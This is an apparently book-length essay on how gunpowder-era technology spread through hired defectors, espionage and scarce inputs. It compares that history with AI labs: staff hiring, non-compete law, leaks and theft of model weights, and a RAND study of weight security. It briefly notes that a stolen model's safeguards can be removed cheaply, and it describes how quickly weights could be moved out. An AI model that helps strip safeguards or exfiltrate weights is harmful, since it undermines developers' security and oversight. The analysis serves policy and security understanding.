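Early in 1452, according to HistoryNet, a Hungarian founder called Orban offered to cast large bronze guns for the Byzantine emperor, Constantine XI. He then left for the court of the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II. The Greek historian Laonikos Chalkokondyles, quoted in Ancient Origins' *Orban*, wrote that Orban left because he needed a better salary. According to Doukas, another Greek historian of the time, Orban promised Mehmed a gun that could shatter Constantinople's walls but admitted that he did not know how to fire it. The sultan's own gunners had to supply that skill.

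Weapons and Warfare's *Ottoman superguns* describes how the Ottomans had already fired bombards at Constantinople's walls in 1422, to little effect. The article also claims that Mehmed had no technical experts among his own subjects, which is hard to believe of a state that had used cannon for decades. He probably lacked someone who had cast a bronze gun as large as Orban's. Orban's largest gun threw a stone ball weighing roughly half a tonne, but only a few times a day, and Mehmed's many smaller guns did much of the damage. Since the attackers also outnumbered the defenders by perhaps ten to one, the city might have fallen without Orban.

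Orban had taught Ottoman founders who already knew most of the trade, so they could carry on without him. In 1464 the Ottoman founder Munir Ali cast the Dardanelles Gun, which still exists and was modelled on Orban's bombard.

### Two jewel buyers at Calicut

Calicut, on the south-west coast of India, started much further behind. Its ruler, the Zamorin, was at war with the Portuguese. An eyewitness reported that he had just two cannon and nobody who could load, aim or fire them, according to *The Zamorin's Italian mercenaries* (Maddy, 2009), a blog post that gathers the chroniclers' accounts.

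In 1503 two men from Milan, João Maria and Pietro Antonio, deserted from the Portuguese base at Cochin to the king of Calicut. They had come to India to buy jewels and were not gunfounders by trade. The Italian traveller Ludovico di Varthema, who met them in Calicut two years later, reported that they had made between 400 and 500 guns, large and small, taught local men to make them, and trained 15 of the king's servants to shoot. That is about four guns a week, so if the number is right, most of the guns must have been small and local workers must have done much of the casting.

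The guns may not have been very good. The Portuguese chronicler Castanheda describes a battery of five guns that the Italians placed close to a Portuguese ship in a narrow channel, and says every shot missed or did no harm. According to a later history of Cochin, the guns threw stones no faster than a man could.

The Portuguese commander Lopo Soares demanded the two men back, but Calicut delayed its answer for days, and he broke off the talks. According to *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, the pair spent those days urging officials not to hand them over. They told Varthema that the king had forced them to make artillery, but they were hoping for a Portuguese pardon, which gave them a strong motive to say so. Castanheda wrote instead that they had offered their services and earned high rewards.

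In 1506 the Italians planned to escape with Varthema's help, and local merchants had them killed. That March, Varthema saw a Calicut fleet of 209 vessels carrying large and small artillery "after our custom". Those guns were probably made while the Italians were alive, so they do not show that Calicut could make such guns without foreign help. Four Venetians were casting cannon there between about 1505 and 1507, and by 1546 Portuguese settlers were selling guns and powder to the Zamorin. Calicut had learned to make guns of some kind, but it kept hiring foreign founders and buying guns from foreigners. The accounts do not show whether this was because its own founders could do no better or because foreign help was easier to get.

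### Japanese defectors in Korea

Japanese visitors showed guns in Korea in the 1550s, before the country had any musketeers, and one of them stayed and received a military post. If those guns were matchlocks, Korea employed an expert in them nearly forty years before the Japanese invasion but made little use of him.

After 1592, Japanese soldiers began to desert or surrender to the Koreans. The court soon recognized the value of sparing those who could make guns or powder, or teach shooting. The best known of these soldiers took the Korean name Kim Ch'ungsŏn and supposedly taught the Koreans to make muskets and powder. Much of his story comes from writings that his family published long after his death, so the details are doubtful.

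It is hard to isolate what the defectors added. Yi Sun-sin's report credits his smiths and their captured guns, not a Japanese teacher. The smiths had not quite matched the part that lit the powder, and someone who had used or repaired the original could have helped most with that. Chinese officers were teaching drill at the same time, and both Chinese and Japanese experts worked in the new Korean workshops. Local craftsmen carried on the work and began to specialise as locksmiths and screwsmiths, and the Korean matchlock had its mature form by the end of the seventeenth century.

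### Kong Youde joins the Manchus

In 1633 Kong Youde, a Ming officer whose troops had mutinied, crossed the sea to join the Manchus, who were fighting the Ming from the north-east. He brought more than ten thousand people, a fleet and European-style cannon. Many of his men came from Dengzhou, a port where the governor had trained artillerymen with help from Portuguese gunners.

The Manchus could already cast such guns when Kong arrived. In a raid in 1629, their leader Hong Taiji had captured a Chinese gun crew that knew the new casting methods. He also offered large rewards to any skilled gunner or founder who would join him. Within two years, Subrahmanyam and Parker report, he had forty new European-style guns and the crews to work them. Kong added a whole trained unit, which Hong Taiji kept under its own commander. The unit had experience of aiming at distant targets, which would have been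 hard to learn from a captured gun.

The Ming had already brought in gunners from Macau when their emperor summoned about 400 more experts from there. The merchants of Canton sabotaged the mission because they feared he would reward their foreign rivals with trading privileges.

After Kong's arrival, the Manchus kept adding Chinese gunners to their army, and by 1645, when their artillery breached the walls of Yangzhou, they no longer depended on any one defector. Yet in the 1670s the Kangxi emperor, Hong Taiji's grandson, turned to the Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest, who oversaw the casting of 500 more guns. A state that could keep making a gun it knew might still want an outsider for the next design.

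### How often hiring worked

Orban and Kong are famous because the side that hired them won. Other rulers gained much less from recruiting experts. In the early 1470s Uzun Hasan, who ruled much of Iran, asked Venice for guns and experts, but this produced little at first. His son brought in Ottoman and Egyptian specialists and had cannon by the 1480s. The next dynasty captured some of these guns but did not use them at first.

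Subrahmanyam and Parker estimate that perhaps 5,000 renegade Christians were serving local rulers in South Asia by 1600, along with even more men from Ottoman lands. Their pay fell in the seventeenth century as local craftsmen gained experience. This is better evidence that skill had passed to local people than any single defector's story, though the transfer took a century or so. Foreign specialists still found work, and in 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb took the port of Surat after Dutch experts showed his generals how to use gunpowder mines.

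### Hiring between AI laboratories

AI researchers move much more easily than gunfounders did, at least within the United States. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced a new laboratory at Meta and named 11 recruits, most of them from OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's managers said such offers went to very few people.

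The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Anthropic kept 80 percent of its staff for at least two years, and Meta kept 64 percent. SignalFire's career data may be incomplete, and it covers engineers in general rather than the few who know how to run a large training job.

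Business Insider found in May 2025 that Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Llama. Two of them had helped found the French company Mistral.

Fewer AI researchers have moved from the United States to China than headlines about famous returners suggest. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. But the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Those researchers had already settled in the United States, so the figure may not apply to new graduates.

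Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's main papers. They found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek therefore did not depend on mass hiring from American laboratories. It may still have learned a good deal from the quarter with American experience, as laser builders did from a few visits, but most of that quarter had been at universities rather than at the companies that build frontier models.

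### What the law allows

Non-compete clauses forbid employees to join a rival for a set time. California, where most leading American AI developers are based, has refused to enforce most of them since the nineteenth century. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Other states still enforce them to varying degrees.

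Chinese law lets an employer bar senior and technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years after they leave, if it pays them during that time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year before they could join a competitor.

A year away matters more for an AI researcher than it did for a gunfounder like Orban, who could have waited a year and lost almost nothing. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a researcher who sits out a year returns with experience of models whose longest tasks are an eighth as long as those of the newest.

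Trade-secret law is a weaker barrier. American federal law allows a company to sue over stolen secrets, but it does not let a judge keep someone out of a job just because of what that person knows. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint because it contained too little about wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but let xAI file a new version. Some of the allegations concerned employees who took files, which is theft rather than hiring, and it is much harder to sue a researcher who takes only experience.

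### One founder or two hundred researchers

A single founder could set up a foundry if he had metal, fuel and labourers. Two jewel buyers did so at Calicut, at least for simple guns. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of people who know different parts of the work, and data centres that recruits can't bring with them. Kong Youde is a better parallel for hiring AI researchers than Orban, because he brought a trained unit with him.

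Companies have tried to hire whole teams. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its roughly 70 employees, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Seventeen months later his group released MAI-1-preview, the first model it had trained entirely by itself. The model ranked 13th on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The hired team did not quickly produce a leading model, even with Microsoft's money, but this is a poor test because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had limited the models it could train.

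Founders who leave to start a rival show a similar pattern. Mistral opened in April 2023, and within five months it had released a small model that beat a larger Meta model in Mistral's own tests. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. It took them until March 2024 to release a model that, by Anthropic's account, beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, and they raised billions of dollars in the meantime.

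However, some of the most valuable knowledge in AI can be stated in a sentence. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers were making models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same computing power, a model with 70 billion weights and more than four times the text beat one with 280 billion weights. A recruit could easily have passed this rule on, but competitors didn't need to hire anyone to learn it, because DeepMind published it. Open code spreads working methods even more completely, because a follower can run it without understanding every choice behind it.

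Hiring gives a company knowledge that its rivals leave out of their papers, especially which ideas failed. A laboratory that skips a hundred failed experiments saves months of work and a lot of computing time. This knowledge can be put into words, so a few conversations may transfer most of it. The skill of keeping a huge training run going for weeks and noticing problems early is closer to Ali Quli's craft, and acquiring it probably requires hiring the people who have it.

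A single hire can therefore move faster now than in 1500 but usually achieves less alone. Hiring plausibly shortens lags in AI ideas at least as much as it shortened lags in guns, but this is unproven for whole AI models.

### What would show that hiring shortens lags

A count of people who moved does not measure what they changed. A better test compares a company that hired from the leader with a similar one that did not:

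effect of hiring = (hirer's lag after − before) − (other company's lag after − before)

If the hirer's lag falls from nine months to five while the other company's falls from nine to seven, hiring accounts for two months of the hirer's four-month improvement. The other two reflect whatever helped both companies, such as published research.

It is hard to isolate the effect of hiring, because companies tend to hire when they have fallen behind and often buy chips at the same time, as Meta did in 2025. Timing and speciality would help to separate the causes, since a recruit's influence should appear in the first model trained after the move, and mostly in that person's speciality. If a company hired a team that worked on coding and its lag shrank equally in coding, image recognition and everything else, the chips would be a more likely explanation than the hires.

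A change in the law can provide a cleaner comparison. In 1985 Michigan's legislature accidentally made non-compete clauses enforceable while rewriting its competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then moved between employers about 8 percent less than inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. AI offers a similar contrast between staff in London, who can be made to wait a year before joining a rival, and staff in California, who can't. If hiring spreads know-how, methods known mainly to the London staff should reach rivals later than methods known in California. The comparison would not work for methods that DeepMind published or that its staff discussed with friends at other companies.

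## Stealing secrets: cannon foundries and model weights

A follower can learn what a rival's researcher knows by hiring that person, and what a rival's product reveals by studying it. It can also spy, using deceit, breach of trust or a break-in to get what the rival is deliberately keeping secret. Many real cases combine these three channels. How long a lead lasts depends more on what the follower obtains than on how the law classifies the method.

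### One engine, three channels

The French engineer Jacques Constantin Périer used all three channels to acquire a single machine. In 1779 he agreed in London to buy the essential parts and drawings for one of James Watt's new steam engines, to pump water from the Seine for Paris. It was running by August 1781. Périer then built copies in his own workshops and paid no licence fee to Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton. Their exclusive right in France was provisional, because it depended on comparative tests that nobody carried out. Up to this point he was copying a product he had bought, and French law did little to stop him.

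Naegel (2009) writes in *Une machine à vapeur pour la forerie de canons d'Indret* that Périer's copies were always one innovation behind the engines Watt was building. In 1783 Watt developed an engine in which steam pushed the piston in both directions. Périer learned of it only after he sent the Spanish engineer Agustín de Betancourt to England as a spy in 1789. By the usual account, Boulton and Watt showed Betancourt very little, and he worked out the principle by watching an engine at a London flour mill.

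AI has similar mixed cases. Someone who distills a model through accounts opened under false names is buying answers that the provider sells to other people. An engineer is free to move to a rival, but not to take code along. The lag depends more on whether the taker gets a finished machine, a description of one or a person who can build one than on whether the taking was legal.

### How Britain learned to bore its guns

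Founders originally cast cannons hollow by pouring the metal around a core as wide as the bore. The core could shift, leaving the bore off-centre. Casting the gun solid and drilling it out gave a straighter bore. Grace's Guide credits the Swiss founder Jean Maritz, who worked for the French crown, with a horizontal machine for drilling solid castings in about 1734. Conturie notes in *Histoire de la fonderie nationale de Ruelle* that French founders cast all their bronze guns solid from then on.

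Britain acquired solid casting for its bronze guns by hiring a foreign founder, Jan Verbruggen, who had used the method at the Dutch state foundry in The Hague. The Rijksmuseum records that he stopped production there in 1765 after many enquiries and criticisms. In 1770 the Board of Ordnance, which supplied Britain's guns, made him and his son Pieter joint master founders at Woolwich, near London, where both worked for the rest of their lives. The horse-driven boring mill they built there stayed in use until the 1840s, according to the Science Museum Group's *Model of horse-power gun-boring machine*. Their appointment let Britain catch up with France, which had been about 36 years ahead.

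Iron guns were a separate problem, because they were much cheaper than bronze ones and navies needed thousands of them. *British Gunfounding after the Weald* describes how the Carron Company in Scotland made guns from iron smelted with coke, a fuel made from coal. The guns burst so often that the authorities withdrew them from service. In 1774 Anthony Bacon proposed to the board, on behalf of the ironmaster John Wilkinson, that founders should cast iron guns solid and then bore them. Wilkinson's guns did better in tests, and the board ordered all its founders to use this method.

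Wilkinson's patent that year put the principle on public record, and the board wanted as many founders as possible to use it, but many British founders failed to do so. The ironmasters of the Weald, the wooded district of south-east England that had cast most of the country's guns, apparently would not pay for boring mills, and gunfounding there largely ceased. The historian Ruth Rhynas Brown has studied the letters of David Tanner, who took up the new method at Tintern in Wales during the American war. He struggled for years to meet the board's standard and sent excuses when his guns fell short. Secrecy can't explain his trouble, because the method wasn't hidden from him.

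### De la Houlière goes shopping

The British government tried to keep such methods from foreigners. According to the publisher of the historian J. R. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (1998), a British act of 1719 outlawed industrial espionage and the transfer of technology, but France went on recruiting key workers and acquiring British machinery. *On Early Technology Transfer*, from the industrial heritage network ERIH, adds that many Englishmen moved to France, some with their families, and that most were skilled workers about whom little is known.

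Smelting iron with coke was one of the British techniques the French sought. Gabriel Jars, a French mining engineer, toured British ironworks in the 1760s and smelted iron with coke in 1769 at the de Wendel family's works in Hayange, Lorraine. The trial did not lead to regular production. Harris's chapter on coke iron runs from Jars to Wilkinson, according to Routledge's table of contents.

In 1775 Marchant de la Houlière, an army officer with an interest in metallurgy, crossed the Channel to look for ways of refining iron with coal. John Wilkinson's works at Broseley greatly impressed him. According to *William Wilkinson and the casting of guns for the French navy* (Bonnet, 2013), which dates the journey to 1774, he returned with a business plan and a business partner, John's younger brother William. The plan was to build a foundry in France that would melt down old cannon and recast them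 in the English manner.

One of the men who knew the process was willing to sell it to De la Houlière, so he did not need to steal it. The British government would have regarded the deal as the sort of transfer it had outlawed, but it was hiring rather than theft, because the Wilkinsons owned the know-how and were not trying to keep it from him.

The plan met more resistance in France than in Britain. French officers already knew about boring from their bronze guns. According to Naegel, the unfamiliar parts were smelting the iron with coke and remelting it before casting. French founders preferred charcoal iron, and French naval officers did everything they could to make the project fail.

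### Indret and Le Creusot

William Wilkinson arrived in June 1777 at Indret, an island in the Loire below Nantes that was hard to reach and therefore discreet. He had to build everything, including a basin that filled at high tide and turned the boring machinery as it emptied. Personal quarrels and technical disagreements held up the work. The minister of the navy, Antoine de Sartine, reluctantly allowed a horse-driven machine as a stopgap. Local officials reported the first gun, a small one firing a six-pound ball, in August 1778. By then France had entered the American war, so Wilkinson, an Englishman, was casting guns for a navy at war with Britain.

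The Indret foundry and its boring mills were working by early 1779, but Sartine worried that Wilkinson would go home before passing on all his secrets. He sent Ignace de Wendel, an artillery officer from the Hayange family, with a simple letter of recommendation so that de Wendel could look around without arousing suspicion. This was the only covert inspection in the Indret story, and the French government carried it out on its own foundry. Sartine also signed a new contract that raised Wilkinson's pay from 12,000 livres a year to 50,000. Hiring Wilkinson had not been enough to secure all his knowledge.

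De Wendel concluded that good guns needed better iron, which meant building coke-fired blast furnaces. From 1781 he, Wilkinson and the engineer Pierre Toufaire prepared a new works at Le Creusot in Burgundy, near a coalfield. It took enormous capital, some of it from the king. John Wilkinson supplied the cylinders for its steam engines. The works tapped its first coke iron in 1785.

Meanwhile the tidal basin at Indret was filling with silt, and by 1785 the water was running short. Even with enough water, the wheels could drive only four boring machines. Unbored guns piled up at times, until Périer's company supplied a steam engine for a new boring mill. Inspectors accepted the engine in November 1788. It was one of Périer's copies, less advanced than the best Boulton and Watt could have made.

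| Step | Date | Years after 1775 |
|---|---|---|
| First gun cast at Indret | August 1778 | 3 |
| Foundry and boring mills at work | Early 1779 | 4 |
| First coke iron at Le Creusot | 1785 | 10 |
| Steam-driven boring at Indret | 1788 | 13 |
| Most French ironworks still using charcoal | 1815 | 40 |

The table records when the French got each part of the process working, not when their guns became as good as British ones. They probably made good guns some time after their first, since de Wendel's inspection came after the ministry judged the results at Indret insufficient. The first working copy took about three years, compared with one or two for the Tanegashima smiths' matchlock, but Wilkinson was building an entire industrial plant.

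### Why the secret was not enough

Harris traced delays of this kind to workers' skills. The Society for the History of Technology's *John R Harris* sums up his "unsettling thesis" that much of a nation's industrial genius lies with workers near the bottom of the pyramid, and not only with entrepreneurs and inventors. In *Skills, Coal and British Industry in the Eighteenth Century* (1976), he argued that workers who had grown up with coal fires knew how to stoke a furnace and judge its heat, but had never written this down. Although William Wilkinson could draw a coke furnace, he could not bring with him the hundreds of people who had learned to run one.

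Skill explains only part of the delay. In *Négociants en fers et forges à l'anglaise* (2009), Naegel traces the spread of a second British process, puddling, in which a worker stirs molten iron in a coal-fired furnace to remove the carbon. Henry Cort patented it in 1784. French engineers who visited Britain probably knew of it soon afterwards, but puddling works spread in France only between 1817 and 1826. Naegel mentions Franco-British rivalry, Napoleon's blockade of British trade and the large forests that kept charcoal available in some districts. Ironmasters protected from British competition had little reason to change. When peace exposed them to British prices, engineers went back to Britain to study the process, and Parisian iron merchants provided much of the money.

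The French took about ten of the forty years in the table to smelt iron with coke, at one favoured site with a British expert and royal money. For most of the next thirty, other French ironmasters could have followed but did not find it worthwhile. So only the first ten years are good evidence of how hard it is to turn a foreign secret into a working plant.

### What a thief of weights gets

With enough chips, someone who steals a model's weights can use the finished model almost immediately. Removing its safeguards costs little, as Lermen and colleagues showed with Llama. The thief can also train it further on their own data for a particular language or task.

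Whoever holds a stolen model can distil it as effectively as an open-weight one, and can also read the reasoning that a closed provider hides from customers. The defences against distillation that Anthropic announced in October 2026 would not protect a model whose weights had already been stolen. A thief who can reach a model that its developer is still testing also does not have to wait for its release, as a distiller does.

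Moving the file is the easy part of stealing a model's weights. Closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but the weights of Kimi K3 would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second could transfer that in a little over six hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take 26 days. Some developers therefore limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold their weights, so that security staff have more time to notice a theft.

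The weights do not contain the developer's training data, the training code, or a record of which experiments failed. A specialist can learn much about the model's design from the file, but not how its makers chose that design or kept the training run stable. To build the next model, the thief has to supply all of this and needs far more computing power than it takes to run the stolen one.

### Two leaks

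In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama models to approved researchers. About a week later someone leaked them on a public forum. Within another week or so the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop, and hobbyists were soon adapting the models to their own purposes.

The leaked files did not help anyone train a model like Llama from scratch. When a group led by the company Together tried to do so, it started by rebuilding the training data from the description in Meta's published paper. The paper was like the plans for a gun, while the weights were like the gun itself. People who had only the weights had to wait until Meta released Llama 2 in July for a better model from the same source.

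In January 2024 a strong model of unknown origin appeared online under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, the following month, so those who had taken the leaked copy were behind again within weeks. Both leaks happened without a break-in, after the developer had shared the weights with outsiders and at least one of them broke the terms.

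### Plans stolen from Google and OpenAI

The best-documented theft of AI secrets resembles the cannon story more closely, because the thief took plans. From May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, including the system that makes thousands of chips work together, but did not contain a model's weights.

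Prosecutors said that Ding was meanwhile discussing becoming technology chief of one Chinese company and had founded another, in Shanghai. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office to make it look as if Ding was working there while he was in China. Google uncovered the main uploads only around the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after they began. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

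A company holding Ding's files would still have needed chips, a data centre and engineers able to build what the files described. The verdict establishes that Ding stole the files and meant to benefit China, but it does not establish that anyone there built a working system from them. De la Houlière's plan would have had the same weakness without William Wilkinson, though Ding, unlike de la Houlière, could also have taught others what he had stolen.

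The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details from employees' discussions of their work but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company told its staff but not the public or the police, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. Outsiders learned of the breach more than a year after it happened.

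That delay is a reason for caution about the main negative finding. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a leading closed model's weights, whether through a break-in or as an insider. Bengio and colleagues had found the same a year earlier. The American accusations of 2026 against Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese developers concerned model outputs, not weights. But a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may too, so a successful theft by a state could remain unknown for years.

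### How well the weights are guarded

In 2024, RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published the most detailed study of weight theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, identifies 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines five matching security levels, so a developer at level 3, for example, could probably stop attackers up to the third class.

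| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

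The study recommended measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and preparing for dishonest employees. Its researchers thought that defending against the strongest attackers would need much more investment over several years. A determined state might still try to steal the weights, because a theft in the fourth class would cost $10 million, a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model.

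Companies have tightened their security since the study appeared. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection for the weights of its new model, Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It said these measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers and did not claim they would stop a state that made a special effort against the company. Such measures may be enough to protect a lead between firms, but a lead between states depends on stopping state attackers of that kind.

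Outsiders can't easily check how well any developer meets these levels, because publishing a full account of the defences would help attackers. The lack of known thefts could mean that security is good or that thefts have gone undetected.

### How long one theft lasts

Suppose that a follower normally runs L months behind the leader, and that it steals the leader's newest model. If the stolen model does nothing to speed up the follower's own research, its lag t months after the theft is:

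lag = the smaller of t and L

A follower that steals the leader's newest model is level at first, then falls a month further behind each month as the leader keeps improving. If the follower normally lags by seven months, its own models will match the stolen one after seven months, leaving it where it would have been without the theft. If it needs a month to get the stolen model running, the benefit lasts six months. To stay within four months of the leader by theft alone, it would have to steal a new model every four months, and being discovered once could end its access.

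The French benefited in the opposite order. William Wilkinson's knowledge produced no guns for three years, but it then left them with a foundry that could make thousands and keep running without him. The foundry was still making cannon in the 1820s.

The formula probably understates how much a capable thief gains. A developer that already trains good models could use the stolen one to teach its next model, which would shrink its lag for a while. The two forecasts discussed earlier put the value of learning from American models at between two and seven months, and weights should be worth more than outputs alone. The advantage would also last longer if the stolen model could do much of an AI researcher's work, such as writing training programs or planning experiments, because it would then supply some of the skill that weights normally don't provide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI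 researcher, argued in 2024 that stolen training methods mattered more than stolen weights for the time being, because better methods make all of a rival's own chips more productive. He expected weights to matter more once models could do AI research themselves.

Theft therefore supports the claim that AI's channels of transfer are at least as fast as those for guns, but only for one model at a time. A thief who takes plans, as Ding did, still has to do something like the work at Indret, whereas stealing weights lets him skip that work until he needs a better model.

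## What copying does not supply: powder, drill and computing power

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them, just as a soldier who captured a musket needed powder to fire it. The third step of the argument that AI leads will be short assumes that AI has no chokepoint to hold followers back. An input is a chokepoint only if followers need it, cannot easily make or replace it, and can be denied it by someone else. Charcoal, an ingredient of gunpowder, was not a chokepoint because anyone with trees could make it.

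### Saltpetre, repairs and iron guns

Gunpowder was about three-quarters saltpetre (potassium nitrate) by weight, and the rest was charcoal and sulphur. Saltpetre forms where bacteria break down dung and urine in soil. Makers washed it out of the soil with water, boiled the liquid and let the crystals settle. The process was well known but yielded little, and English collectors dug up the floors of stables and dovecotes to find enough. In Bihar, in eastern India, the climate left far more saltpetre on the ground.

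Japan could make guns before it had a reliable supply of saltpetre. According to a history in the Nippon Foundation's online library, the pirate chief Wang Zhi made enormous profits by shipping saltpetre from China and Siam. Later, villagers in the mountains of Gokayama produced it by fermenting earth, plants and silkworm droppings in pits under their houses. Knowing how to make saltpetre did not ensure an adequate supply. In Korea, an official named Ch'oe Musŏn learned the method from a Chinese merchant in the 1370s, but Korean armies were still short of saltpetre in the 1590s.

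Only some buyers depended on gun sellers for repairs. Springs broke and barrels cracked, but any society with experienced ironworkers could learn to mend them. People without a smith nearby had to take their guns to the seller.

Cast-iron cannon were harder to make. Founders in the Weald cast their first one-piece iron cannon in 1543, and such guns cost at most a third as much as bronze ones. Elizabeth I's government restricted exports in 1574, but smugglers kept selling the guns abroad, even to Spain. Dutch merchants then invested in Swedish ironworks and brought in skilled workers from what is now Belgium. Sweden was exporting iron guns in quantity by the 1620s and 1630s, so England's advantage lasted about eighty years. During that time, rivals could still buy bronze guns at a higher price.

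### One supplier or several

The Haudenosaunee depended on Europeans for powder and new barrels, and they repeatedly asked colonial governments to send them gunsmiths. In *Thundersticks* (2016), the historian David Silverman argues that Native peoples came to depend on firearms but rarely on any one colony, because Dutch, English, French and other traders competed for their business.

In two wars a supplier did withhold powder. The Wampanoag leader Metacom went to war with the New England colonies in 1675, and his forces soon ran short of powder. That winter he moved west, closer to the markets on the Hudson River. Governor Edmund Andros of New York encouraged the Mohawk to attack Metacom's camp, and their attack cut him off from the traders at Albany. Hunger and disease also weakened his side, and he was killed in August 1676.

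Native peoples of the Great Lakes lost their choice of supplier in 1760, when Britain conquered New France. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut the customary gifts of powder and restricted its sale. In 1763 a coalition that included the Odawa leader Pontiac captured eight British forts but failed to take Detroit or Fort Pitt. The coalition was short of powder, and French officers in the Illinois country refused to supply it. Britain could withhold powder this time, but doing so had helped to start the war, and Britain restored trade and gifts to end it.

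Britain had much less success against its own colonists. In October 1774 it banned exports of arms and powder to them. Orlando Stephenson (1925), in *The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776*, calculated that more than nine-tenths of the rebels' powder in the first two and a half years of the war was imported or made from imported saltpetre. Much of the powder was French and passed through Caribbean islands such as the Dutch colony of St Eustatius.

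France had powder to sell partly because it had overcome a saltpetre shortage of its own. In the late 1750s Britain's East India Company took control of Bihar's saltpetre, and France ran short during the Seven Years' War. In 1775 the French crown made a new public administration responsible for gunpowder, with the chemist Antoine Lavoisier as one of its directors, and it soon increased the supply of saltpetre from French soil. France therefore took nearly twenty years to replace the supply it had lost, even though its workers already knew how to make saltpetre.

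### Why bans on gun sales leaked

A ban on sales works only if nearly every seller obeys it. If ten merchants each independently have a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The ban also raises the price a merchant can get by breaking it.

New Netherland, the Dutch colony on the Hudson, made selling guns to Native people a capital crime in 1639. A Dutch report from the 1640s nevertheless estimated that traders had given the Mohawk enough guns and powder for 400 men. Buyers paid twenty beaver skins for a musket. Colonial governments also undermined their own bans because they wanted armed Native allies against other colonies. The Portuguese ban in West Africa held better until Dutch and English merchants arrived in large numbers.

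### Drill, pay and taxes

A ruler with guns and powder still had to train soldiers and pay them. Drill mattered because a matchlock took so long to reload. To keep up continuous fire, an army needed:

ranks = time to reload ÷ time between volleys

If soldiers took 50 seconds to reload and officers wanted a volley every 5 seconds, the formation had to be ten ranks deep. Cutting the reloading time to 30 seconds reduced this to six ranks, so the same number of men could cover a wider front. The Dutch used ten ranks in the 1590s, and the Swedes used six by about 1630. Jacob de Gheyn's Dutch drill book of 1607 divided the handling of a musket into 43 positions. Another army could copy the book quickly, but its soldiers still needed months of practice together.

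Soldiers who drill all year cannot also farm, so others must feed them. Korea founded its Military Training Agency in 1593 but did not introduce a rice tax on farmland to support the agency's musketeers, archers and swordsmen until 1602. The Nippon Foundation text describes a similar change in Japan, where lords moved samurai off the land and into castle towns as armies grew and relied more on infantry.

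Money could matter more than guns, even in a famous gunpowder victory like Panipat. Subrahmanyam and Parker read Babur's own account of the battle as giving firearms a fairly limited part. Sultan Ibrahim Lodi was much richer than Babur and could have hired enough mercenaries to crush him, but in Babur's view the sultan could not bring himself "to part with his treasury".

Two and a half centuries later, the Maratha ruler Mahadji Sindhia bought a whole military system. In 1784 he hired Benoît de Boigne, an officer from Savoy, to raise infantry on the European model, and assigned him land whose revenue paid the troops. By 1803 the army's cannon impressed British officers. But when war began that year, the East India Company offered pensions to British officers serving Sindhia's successor, and many left. Randolf Cooper, in *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India* (2003), argues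 that the Company won largely by buying off these officers, rather than through better weapons or discipline. Sindhia's successor had workshops that could make modern guns, but he still depended on officers whom a richer rival could pay to leave.

### Money, organisation and complexity

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), a study of later weapons, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that an innovation spreads more slowly the more money it takes and the more an armed force has to change to use it. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already uses the technology. To judge whether an organisation can change, he looks at how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old it is.

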